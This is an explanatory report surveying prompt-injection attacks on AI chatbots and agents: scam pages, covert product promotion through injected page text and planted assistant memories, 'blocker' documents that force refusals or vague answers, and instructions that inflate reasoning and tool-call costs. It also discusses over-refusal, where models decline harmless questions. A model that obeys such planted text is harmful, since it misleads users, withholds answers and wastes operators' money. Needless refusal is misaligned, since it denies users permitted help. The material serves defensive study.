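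An operator can also check the page before the model reads it. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a filter, which caught 44.2 per cent of the unreliable pages and cut attack success by roughly half. They had not tried to make the pages inconspicuous, so a careful scammer would probably get more pages past the filter. Reminding the model that websites may be unreliable made little difference.

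**Showing the full address** lets users see where a link goes before they click. This helps users who know the real address, though in a hurry they could easily miss a wrong ending. The fake DeBank site had the right name with an unusual ending, and Luo's imitation differed from the original only in its ending. Seeing a wrong address or phone number doesn't help someone who asked because they didn't know the right one.

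**Limiting links to cited sources** means that the application shows only the addresses of pages it has retrieved. This blocks invented links and the "printable version" link in the comment under the banana bread recipe, because the application read the recipe page but never opened that link. It does nothing when the scam page is a source, as in both of Zscaler's cases and all of Luo's. An agent can also turn a scam page into a source by opening the link during its search.

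An operator can go further and remove links altogether. According to Rehberger, Amazon did this in its business assistant, Amazon Q, to stop links that carried data out. Users can still copy an address from the text or dial a number, though, and the assistant is less useful without links. A narrower option, which follows from Zscaler's test, is to fetch the official site whenever a user asks about a named company and give it to the model for comparison. This requires a reliable record of official sites, which the operator is least likely to have for the small businesses whose customers most need the check.

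For agents, the equivalent safeguard is to ask the user before paying or sending anything, so that the user can check the amount and the recipient and refuse if necessary. But the people in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to notice a problem even when an alert interrupted their work, and a request to approve a $3 licence key during a coding task looks fairly ordinary.

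## Promotion that neither the user nor the operator agreed to

Unlike a scam, covert promotion can involve a real product and an honest shop. Suppose a shop adds text to its page telling AI systems to recommend its loaf tin, and a chatbot does so when a cook asks which one to buy. The tin may be good, but the cook and the chatbot's operator both think the chatbot compared several tins on their merits, and other shops may have lost a sale.

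An honest page for the same tin would list its size, material and price, and would probably include some praise. If the chatbot recommends the tin because it is the right size and costs less than the others, it has done what the cook asked. The shop wrote the page to sell tins, but the chatbot used it as information about the tin.

### The advertising that operators sell

Operators also sell advertising around chatbot answers, a business that grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February. Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers see them, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored, places it apart from the answer and says that ads do not influence what ChatGPT writes. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads, so someone looking up recipes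 may see an ad for a meal kit. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Google sells labelled ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that it would keep ads out of conversations with Claude, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

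Technically, a labelled ad differs from covert promotion because it does not have to be part of the generated answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* reports that ChatGPT selects ads in a system separate from the one that generates replies. Promotion from an injected instruction has to appear in the reply itself, where nothing marks it as advertising.

Some paid formats bring adverts and replies closer together. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an ad and then chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent's replies are part of the advert, but the user chose to open the chat and the operator sold the space. An operator could also tell its own model to favour a sponsor and not disclose it, without any injection. Most experiments on how users respond to hidden adverts tested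 this arrangement, so their results should be applied with some care to covert promotion that the operator didn't agree to.

### Where ordinary optimisation ends

Sellers have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. Search engines recommend some of these techniques, such as descriptive web addresses, and prohibit others, such as stuffing a page with keywords, as Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr note in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). When sellers adjust their text for AI answers, they usually call it generative engine optimisation.

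In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a product description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. This question helps to separate optimisation from covert promotion. It is easy to answer for a loaf tin's dimensions, which inform a buyer, and for an instruction to the chatbot, which does not. It is harder to answer for a claim that the tin is the best on the market, because shops made such claims to human customers long before chatbots existed.

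Nestaas and colleagues tested planted text that echoed the user's request. The attacker's camera was the only product in 36 per cent of answers when the wording matched closely, and in at most 9 per cent otherwise. Search companies generally approve of matching a page to what people search for, so the researchers doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between manipulation and acceptable optimisation.

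*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article in 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), describes Chinese firms that promote clients' brands by publishing batches of promotional articles, invented reviews and fake expert profiles for AI systems to find. Some AI platforms recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. A typical firm asks chatbots the same question before and after its work, and treats the job as done once the client's brand appears in the answers. Many clients are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms. The firms promote these brands covertly without injecting any instructions, and their false reviews are also misinformation.

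### An instruction in the page

The most direct way to promote a product covertly is to put an instruction in a page that the model reads, as in Clop and Teglia's coupon test. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues tried this on live services, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website, then asked both services for recommendations from that site.

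In one test with two comparable cameras, Bing always recommended both when there was no injection. When one camera's page contained an injected instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already recommended the attacker's camera every time, so the whole effect came from recommending its rival less often.

The researchers then had an invented camera compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0 per cent of answers without the injection and 59.4 per cent with it. The injection made up for the camera's lack of a known name, since Bing recommended the real cameras in 57.9 per cent of answers.

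A seller can also use one page to promote another. Nestaas and colleagues planted an instruction on a separate page to make Bing cite one invented newspaper and ignore the others. This worked at most 25 per cent of the time, while instructions on the promoted product's own page worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time. In four out of five successful attempts, Bing's answer left out the page that contained the instruction. The seller could then deny involvement, and a user who checked the cited sources would find nothing unusual.

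Tool descriptions could be used for the same kind of promotion. When an attacker changed the description of their own plugin (an add-on that supplies, for example, news or flight times), a model chose it up to 7.2 times as often as a similar competitor. Greatly exaggerated claims were enough to promote the plugin, even without an instruction to choose it.

Most of the search tests named the researchers' own website in the question, which real shoppers would not do. To check whether this mattered, the researchers put an instruction on their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and then asked general questions about the laboratory. Perplexity and OpenAI's GPT-4o both repeated the planted claim that the GitHub page was the most reliable source. Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it ranked first in the search results. So the method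 also worked in ordinary searches if the page already ranked well. However, the results are from 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers it was adding protections.

### Text tuned to climb a ranking

A seller can have a computer search for text that raises a product's position, rather than write an instruction. Kumar and Lakkaraju did this in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024). They gave Llama-2, an open model, a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one of the machines, which cost $199.

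The researchers added a string of placeholder characters to the $199 machine's entry. A program then replaced the characters step by step, using the model's internal numbers to find changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer with that machine. The finished string looked like gibberish to a person. After 100 steps, the machine, which had not appeared in the list before, was at the top, although it poorly matched a request for something affordable.

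The effect was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the catalogue. The string improved the $199 machine's rank in about 40 per cent of 200 trials and made no difference in about 60 per cent. For an $89 machine that usually ranked second, the string lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the catalogue while the program searched for the string restored most of the benefit.

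Many researchers have since proposed methods of their own, but each group tended to use its own products, model and scoring. Nimase and colleagues put 15 methods through the same test, with 729 target products and documents in lists of seven to ten. For each target, they calculated the normalised rank gain (NRG):

NRG = (r_b − r_a) / (L − 1)

Here r_b and r_a are the target's ranks before and after the change to its description, and L is the number of items in the list. A move from last place to first scores 1, and no movement scores 0. The researchers shuffled each list ten times and used the median rank so that a single lucky order could not determine the result.

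The strongest method tests successive versions of the text on the ranking model and keeps those that do best. Its average gain was 0.179, or between one and two places in a list of ten, and it moved 24 per cent of the targets into first place. The best method that only had a model rewrite the description gained 0.125 and moved 22 per cent into first place. It needed no access to the ranking model, so a shop owner could do the same with an ordinary chatbot.

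Optimised strings like Kumar and Lakkaraju's did worst, gaining 0.031 or less. Their own method gained 0.013 and moved none of its 30 targets into first place. This comparison is somewhat unfair to their method, because no method gained more than 0.07 on those 30 products. The attacker also had the model's internal numbers but not the exact instructions the ranking system would use. Real sellers would usually not have those instructions either, so the low figure is probably more realistic than the coffee machine result.

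Nimase and colleagues also show how much a published result can depend on the test. They scored the same texts from StealthRank, another string-based method, in two ways, and the average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation program and 0.05 with the shared test. The tests differed in several details, and the researchers did not determine which caused the drop. Gains also depended on the ranking model, and no method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four models tested to influence. None of the four was a leading model in 2026, so current shopping assistants may respond differently.

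### When every seller injects

If one shop gains from an injected instruction, its competitors have a reason to add their own. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing listings, and varied how many of them contained an injection. Let I(k) be how often the search engine recommends a seller who injects when k of the other three do so too, and let H(k) be the rate for a seller who stays honest in the same situation. The results followed this pattern:

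I(k) > H(k) for each k from 0 to 3, but I(3) < H(0)

The four sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by injecting, whatever the others do, but when all four inject, each gets fewer recommendations than if none had.

Users lose as well. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several injections. The cook would then get no recommendation for a loaf tin, even though all four shops may sell good ones. If the chatbot still recommends a tin, its choice may depend on which shop's instruction it followed.

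The dilemma could disappear if injecting carried a penalty. *E-GEO* (2025) tested a simple penalty by telling the ranking models to rank products with manipulative descriptions lower and to list those products. It tried 14 kinds of manipulative rewriting, including direct instructions and made-up evidence, and found that the penalty hurt the rankings of openly manipulative descriptions. Methods that searched for higher-ranking text moved towards ordinary prose, which the models rarely flagged. *E-GEO* concludes that the remaining gains came from better content. That seems generous, because a better description does not improve the product, and the models that ranked the products also decided what counted as manipulation.

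Nimase and colleagues used a separate model as a judge and set it to flag 6 per cent of the unaltered descriptions. At that setting, it caught 60 per cent of the strongest method's texts when one model had written them, but only 22 per cent when another had. A platform could instead rewrite every description before ranking the products, but *SCI-Defense* (2026) points out that this also changes honest listings and does not show which sellers cheated. The platform therefore cannot penalise them, so the incentive to inject remains.

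### An instruction saved in memory

An instruction in a page affects an answer only while the page is in the prompt. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing requests for later conversations. If an outsider gets a promotional note into this memory, it can affect later answers without the retriever having to find the outsider's page again. The cook could click a summary button under a recipe in March and get a promotional answer about loaf tins in May, with nothing on the screen to connect the two.

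In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying this. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, and food and recipe sites. One of the companies was a security vendor. Some news reports mistakenly gave the number of companies as 50.

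The companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links requested a summary but also tried to save a note. Many of the notes described the company as a source to trust or cite in future. The most aggressive ones contained whole sales pitches, including product features. Several promoted sites that gave health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do more damage than one for a household product. Another promoted a web address that people could easily mistake for a well-known site's.

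Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory". A business can therefore add such a button without knowing how injected instructions work, and some owners may see the button as ordinary marketing.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a recommendation, and it did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It did report that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

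The count of 31 companies is also a poor measure of how common the practice is. It covers only links in email, so it leaves out buttons on pages that nobody emailed, and the real number could be much higher. Microsoft advises customers to find such links by searching for words about memory and trust. If its own researchers searched this way, they would have missed links that try to influence only the current answer.

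*Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which researchers planted false memories in AI agents and influenced their later answers and actions. Attackers may not need a button to plant a memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

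### Whether users notice, and what they choose

Covert promotion pays only if it changes what people buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether it does in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 people who often read ebooks. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

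| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

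The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of all participants reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded without being told to hide it, and only 14.6 per cent when it was told to hide it. Those who did notice bias could usually name the right books.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions is the closest match to a case where a seller has only raised a product's rank. Being first in that chatbot's list made little difference, and the result did not differ significantly from the search page's. The effect was much larger when the chatbot argued for a book. A seller may therefore gain more from an instruction that makes the chatbot praise a product than from one that moves it up a list, although many real chatbots do both when they recommend something.

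The participants did not seem to regret their choices much. Salvi and colleagues let them exchange the book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

In this experiment the operator instructed the chatbot, which could then steer the whole conversation. An outsider's instruction might add only one sentence to one answer, or the model might ignore it. The 40.7 per cent figure for hidden persuasion is therefore probably closer to the maximum effect of covert promotion than to its usual effect. Other studies also suggest that people overlook hidden adverts. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), many participants said afterwards that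 the chatbot had influenced their decisions. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often failed to recognise personalised ads in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising.

Salvi and colleagues point out that most earlier research on AI persuasion measured changes of opinion, largely on social and political issues. There is good reason to doubt that those results apply to shopping. People often already hold a view on a political issue, but the cook probably has no view about which of four unfamiliar loaf tins is best. When products are nearly equal, a slight preference can decide the sale. The cook has also asked for a recommendation and may buy a tin within minutes, before any effect has time to fade.

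In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent. The book cost participants only the $1 they could have had instead. People spending more of their own money might compare products more carefully and trust the chatbot less after a bad purchase.

### Disclosure and memory controls

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6 per cent called ads inside answers unacceptable and 4.2 per cent called them acceptable. The paper concludes that users will tolerate such ads only if they are clearly disclosed, responsible and relevant to the conversation, and adds that legal guidance also supports marking them.

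A duty to label ads is easy to apply when the operator sells them. With covert promotion, the operator doesn't know there is an ad to label, and the seller, who does know, can't control how the answer appears. A disclosure rule would therefore have to make the seller responsible for planting the promotion. Even a clear label may not protect users very well. In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the share of sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

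Users may be able to protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots whose operator had steered them towards sponsored products. A short request for a table defeated most of the steering. The strongest request tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A table might also help the cook see that the promoted tin costs more than the others, but it would be less useful if an injected instruction had removed the other tins from the answer.

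Most assistants with a memory let users see what it contains. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can read their saved memories, delete individual entries or turn the feature off. Microsoft recommends checking saved memories regularly and deleting anything unfamiliar. This works for a whole sales pitch, which would stand out, but a note that a recipe site is a good source looks like something the user might have asked the assistant to remember. Users also have to know that the list exists and think to open it.

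Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. But the same model that followed the planted note writes the explanation, so it may give plausible reasons without mentioning the note.

An assistant could ask the user before saving anything that came from a link or a web page. A cook who clicked a button on a recipe site could then refuse while the site was still on the screen. The assistant could also record where each note came from, so that an operator who discovered that a certain button was planting notes could find and delete them for everyone who had clicked it.

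## Making the application refuse or give no answer

A refusal attack is an injection that makes an application decline to answer or give a useless fixed reply. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses customer reviews to answer questions, and a customer asks whether the coating on a loaf tin flakes off. Four reviewers say that it does. The chatbot replies that it doesn't have enough information, because the tin's maker has posted a fifth review designed to produce that reply.

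Researchers often call this "denial of service", but the term has other meanings. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a community-written list of security risks, covers attacks that run up the operator's bill and attacks that crash the system with very large inputs. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition shifted the entry's focus to cost. In the loaf tin case, the system runs normally and the reply costs about as much as any other. NIST's category of availability attacks is broad enough to include all of these.

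### Who wants silence, and why users miss it

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, give examples of people who might want to suppress an answer. A business owner may want to hide bad reviews, someone with a criminal record may want to hide news articles about it, and an employee may want to keep customers' complaints from managers. These people usually can't delete the documents, which belong to others, so they add one of their own.

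Google found many websites with instructions meant to deter AI readers. The site owner usually wants only to keep their own page out of the answer, so the chatbot could skip that page and use others. If it gives no answer at all, the user loses information that the owner had no reason to block. The instructions may not come from the owner, since Khodayari and colleagues point out that contributors to a page can embed them too.

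Users have little reason to suspect an attack when an application fails to answer, because this often happens without one. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hoist with His Own Petard* that, before they attacked it, their test system left 13 per cent of questions unanswered in two standard question sets and 43 per cent in a third, where questions require combining facts from several documents. Safety filters can also block harmless questions. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

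A refusal also contains no claim about the loaf tin that a fact checker could test. The cook may conclude that no reviewer mentioned the coating, and buy the tin.

### One document against one question

Shafran and colleagues tested whether a single document, which they call a blocker, could stop a system from answering a chosen question. Their attacker can add a document and edit it repeatedly, but can't change other people's documents. The attacker can also ask the system questions and read the replies, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses.

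The attacker knows the exact wording of the victim's question. This is realistic for applications that offer ready-made questions, such as a button on the loaf tin's page for asking about the coating. The system retrieves five documents, so the blocker has to prevent an answer despite four genuine ones.

The researchers took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million web documents. They tested six open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They designed each blocker to make the system give one of three excuses: a lack of information, a risk of harmful content or a risk of false information. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it without the blocker but not with it. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, and it agreed with a human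 reader in over 90 per cent of the cases checked.

| Kind of blocker | Questions jammed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction | Under 10% to 90% | Depends on the model obeying instructions in documents |
| Text written by another language model | 1% to 53% | Usually the least effective |
| Text tuned by repeated trials on the target system | 28% to 73% | Looks like gibberish and transfers poorly to other models |

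The ranges are wide because results varied with the model, the excuse and the collection. In one setting, an injected instruction stopped Llama-2-7B from answering 90 per cent of questions when the excuse was a lack of information, but only 34 per cent when it was a risk of false information.

A blocker takes the place of one genuine document, so the system might have failed only because that document was missing. To test this, the researchers had the system retrieve only four documents, with no blocker. Llama-2-7B stopped answering 10 per cent of the questions, Mistral 5 per cent and Vicuna-7B none. The blockers' content therefore caused most of the refusals.

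The tuned blockers were easy to detect by their perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for genuine documents. A plain instruction reads naturally, so this check would miss it.

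The tuned blockers also did badly against models they were not made for. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13 per cent of questions. Blockers tuned directly against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash jammed three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively. Those samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that larger models could also be jammed.

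Rewording the question before the search cut the attack's success rate to between 2 and 16 per cent. It also made the system lose its answer in 5 to 14 per cent of cases without an attack. In one case, the rewording translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B answered as if the question were about Passover.

### When caution becomes a weakness

Shafran and colleagues argue that existing safety scores do not measure resistance to jamming, and that models with higher scores may even be easier to jam. They explain that models score higher partly for being reluctant to produce unsafe text, and some blockers exploit that reluctance. Of the three models they compared, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and other properties, but it was the easiest to jam.

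Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and one of the three was a different version of Mistral from the one that was jammed. Two other benchmarks also rated Llama-2-7B among the safest models, while another sometimes rated it less safe than its competitors. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that an operator can't rely on a high safety score as a sign that a model will resist jamming.

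The underlying problem is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Developers train models to be safe partly by showing them harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with cues in those requests, and that some of these cues are harmless, so models also refuse harmless requests that contain them. Developers have not solved this. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes over-refusal as a frequent result of safety training and finds that existing remedies do little to explain why it happens.

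Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in retrieved documents also made models refuse harmless questions about medicine, chemistry and general topics. The effect depended on how much harmful text there was, how it was arranged and the model used. Suo and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately trigger models' safety refusals on ordinary questions.

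Developers can't fix this by training models to answer everything. If no review mentions the coating, the chatbot should say so, and if two sources give different doses of a medicine, it should be cautious about choosing one. Attackers would find it harder to stop a model that always answered, but easier to mislead it with a false document. Developers may still be able to reduce one problem without making the other much worse. Maskey and colleagues adjusted models' internal activity while the models answered, and report that this reduced unnecessary refusals while preserving legitimate ones.

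### Newer models

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer refusal attacks on nine models, using 200 questions from each of three collections. They also measured how many attacks got past a filter that screens new documents for injected instructions. The table shows their results on Natural Questions for an older, smaller model and a much stronger one.

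| Source of the attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues, tuned blockers | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Suo and colleagues | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

The older attacks had become much less effective, but the new one worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the small model. Without the filter, it caused refusals on 46 to 95 per cent of questions across all nine models and three collections. It needed no feedback from the target system, so an operator could not detect it by watching for repeated tests of the same question.

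The GPT-5.2 figure may be somewhat high, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the attack documents and judged the refusals. When five weaker models wrote the documents and could reuse only strategies from their own earlier successes, the success rate against GPT-5.2 was between 42 and 66 per cent, which is still high for an attack that adds one document per question. However, the tests used a fixed search followed by one answer. An agent that searches again after a refusal might resist the attack better.

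An attacker may not need to make the application refuse outright. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied documents that lead a model to discuss the subject fluently without answering the question. The loaf tin chatbot might say only that opinions on the coating vary. In their main tests on three small open models, 80 to 98 per cent of answers became vague in this way, and at most 15 per cent became outright refusals.

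Zhang and colleagues used the same automated usefulness score to develop the documents and to measure their success, which could inflate the results. They checked the score against the judgement of four graduate students, who supported it. Their main tests used older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current products would perform.

Vague answers are harder to detect than refusals. A classifier that looks for refusals flagged almost no vague answers, and on the Natural Questions dataset, perplexity was barely better than chance at identifying the documents that caused them. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame gaps in the sources, which would delay any investigation.

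### How an accuracy score can hide a refusal

Suppose the shop tests its chatbot every week on 1,000 questions, including the one about the tin's coating. Let a_i be 1 if the chatbot answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy is

A = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_1000) / 1000

The chatbot answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly before the attack and 869 after the maker posts the blocker, so its accuracy falls from 87.0 to 86.9 per cent. If the shop uses a new random sample of questions each week, chance alone will often move the score by a percentage point or more, and the sample may not include the coating question.

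If 400 customers press the button about the coating that month, none of them will get an answer, although the chatbot's overall score has hardly changed. The chatbot's answers to other questions may not reveal the problem either, because in Shafran and colleagues' tests the retriever never fetched a blocker for a question other than its target.

The shop would be more likely to notice the problem if it compared the chatbot's current replies to each question with its past ones. If the chatbot answered a question for months and then stopped, the shop should check why, especially if the reviews that contained the answer are still there. The shop should also record whether each reply answers the question, because counting refusals would miss vague replies.

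### Finding the document behind a refusal

When the chatbot declines, the operator's software can remove one retrieved document at a time and ask the model again. If the chatbot answers only when the fifth review is missing, that review probably caused the refusal, and the software can use the answer based on the other four. In Shafran and colleagues' test with four documents, the models still answered at least 90 per cent of the questions. This suggests that the method would usually work, though the researchers did not test it as a defence.

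With five documents, the check needs up to five more calls to the model, but only after a refusal. If 13 per cent of questions go unanswered, the check adds at most 0.65 calls per question on average. It could fail if two of the documents are blockers, since removing one would leave the other in place. It would also miss vague answers unless the software first recognised them as failures.

Adding a step to verify refusals is less promising. When Li and colleagues tried it, their attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell only from 76.3 to 75.9 per cent. They attribute this to the attack document, which supplies a plausible safety reason for refusing. Removing documents avoids this problem because it tests which document changes the result, regardless of how convincing the document's reason sounds.

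When a refusal concerns safety, the operator should be careful about automatically answering without the review that caused it. The fifth review might be a genuine warning that the coating is toxic, in which case leaving it out could harm the cook. The chatbot could instead tell the cook that one review prevented an answer, link to it and report that the other four customers complained about flaking. The shop could then check who posted the fifth review.

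The software should use the removal test to identify the source of a refusal, because the model's explanation for refusing may be wrong. No other part of the application should be able to report an expired subscription or a technical fault. The operator's systems can detect whether the database is down, so the chatbot has no reason to rely on a claim in a document.

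## Making the application waste computation and money

Suppose the cook asks how long to bake the banana bread. The chatbot correctly answers 55 minutes, but it takes two minutes to reply instead of a few seconds because a visitor left a comment under the recipe instructing the model to solve a long puzzle first. The operator pays for the extra computation, and the cook may blame the delay on the internet connection.

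Unlike a refusal attack, resource exhaustion can leave the user with a good answer, so the operator may notice only when the bill arrives.

### What a request costs

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, with one price for input (the whole prompt) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, costs $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, as Kumar, Roh and colleagues report in *OVERTHINK* (2025).

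Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Providers charge for these tokens but often hide them from users, so two answers that look identical can cost very different amounts.

Tool calls add to the cost of running an agent. After each call, the agent's software sends the result to the model in another request, which adds another charge. The tool's provider may also charge a fee.

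Operators who run a model on their own machines pay for processors and electricity instead. While it works, the processor keeps data about every token of a conversation in memory, so a very long conversation leaves less memory for other people's requests.

### The amplification factor and who pays

The amplification factor compares the resources a task uses under attack with what the same task uses normally:

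A = R_attack / R_normal

R can count tokens, tool calls, seconds or dollars, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the banana bread question normally takes 7,000 input tokens and 200 reasoning tokens, and the puzzle raises the reasoning tokens to 8,000. The factor is 40 if R counts only reasoning tokens, but about 2 if it counts all tokens.

Under flat pricing, such as a monthly subscription or a free service, the user pays the same however much computation the model uses, and the operator pays for the extra. Under metered pricing, the account owner, often a developer who runs a coding agent, pays for it. Some subscriptions also have a usage allowance, so the user pays nothing extra but may run out halfway through the month.

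### Why a cap on answer length is not enough

The simplest way to waste computation is to make the model write a very long answer. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including one that makes the model less likely to produce the token that ends its reply. Most of these methods involve a user who queries the model directly. Users would notice an unexpectedly long answer, and the operator can limit the damage by capping answer length.

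Needless reasoning is harder to notice because the extra tokens are usually hidden. A cap that includes reasoning tokens still limits the cost of each answer, but the operator can't set it very low without spoiling answers to hard questions.

Repeated tool calls get round the cap because each call leads to a new answer with its own allowance. If each answer is capped at M tokens and an agent gets n answers, the total output can reach n × M, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026). Their experiments capped each answer at 16,384 tokens, so ten answers could contain 163,840. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence, tests repeated calls using false timeout errors that give an agent a reason to try again. A web page that never finishes loading, like the one Google found, could also keep an agent busy.

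A cap on output does not limit input at all. An agent's model needs to know what has already happened, so earlier tool results usually go back into the prompt at every step, and the provider charges for them again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls to the model as

Total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

where P is the size of the first prompt and T is the size of each tool result. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls use 100,000 input tokens and twenty calls use 400,000. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the input, even if every answer is one line long. Honest sessions grow in the same way, and an attacker makes them grow faster by lengthening the results or adding steps. Many providers give a discount on input they have processed recently, which reduces the cost but doesn't remove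 it.

### Who the attacker is

An attacker can plant a puzzle on the baking blog by writing a comment. An attacker who supplies a tool must first persuade a user or operator to connect it, but can then answer the agent repeatedly. *From Shield to Target* calls control of a tool a "significantly stronger capability" than planting text for an agent to fetch.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill, a package of instructions that users install to teach an agent a new task. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a paying customer who wants to cost the service money. Of the five studies in the table, only *OVERTHINK* concerns an attacker who needs just a web page.

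| Study | Attacker | Highest factor | What the figure is | A lower figure from the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Author of a page, document or code file | 46, reasoning tokens | Average over one dataset, for the worst-affected model | 13 on the same dataset, for the least-affected model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Supplier of a tool | 658, output tokens | Average over one set of tasks, for the worst-affected model | 65.5, for the least-affected model |
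| Dong, Lu and colleagues | Publisher of a skill | 16.4, input tokens | Median for the worst-affected model | 2.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Someone who controls the results of a connected tool | 14,293, input tokens | One session, compared with its own first call | 0.88 to 1.31, cost of matched short sessions |
| Yu and colleagues | Customer who supplies both a tool and a request | 93.88, requests to other software | Highest result among selected tasks | 10.3, average over five sets of business tasks |

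### Needless reasoning

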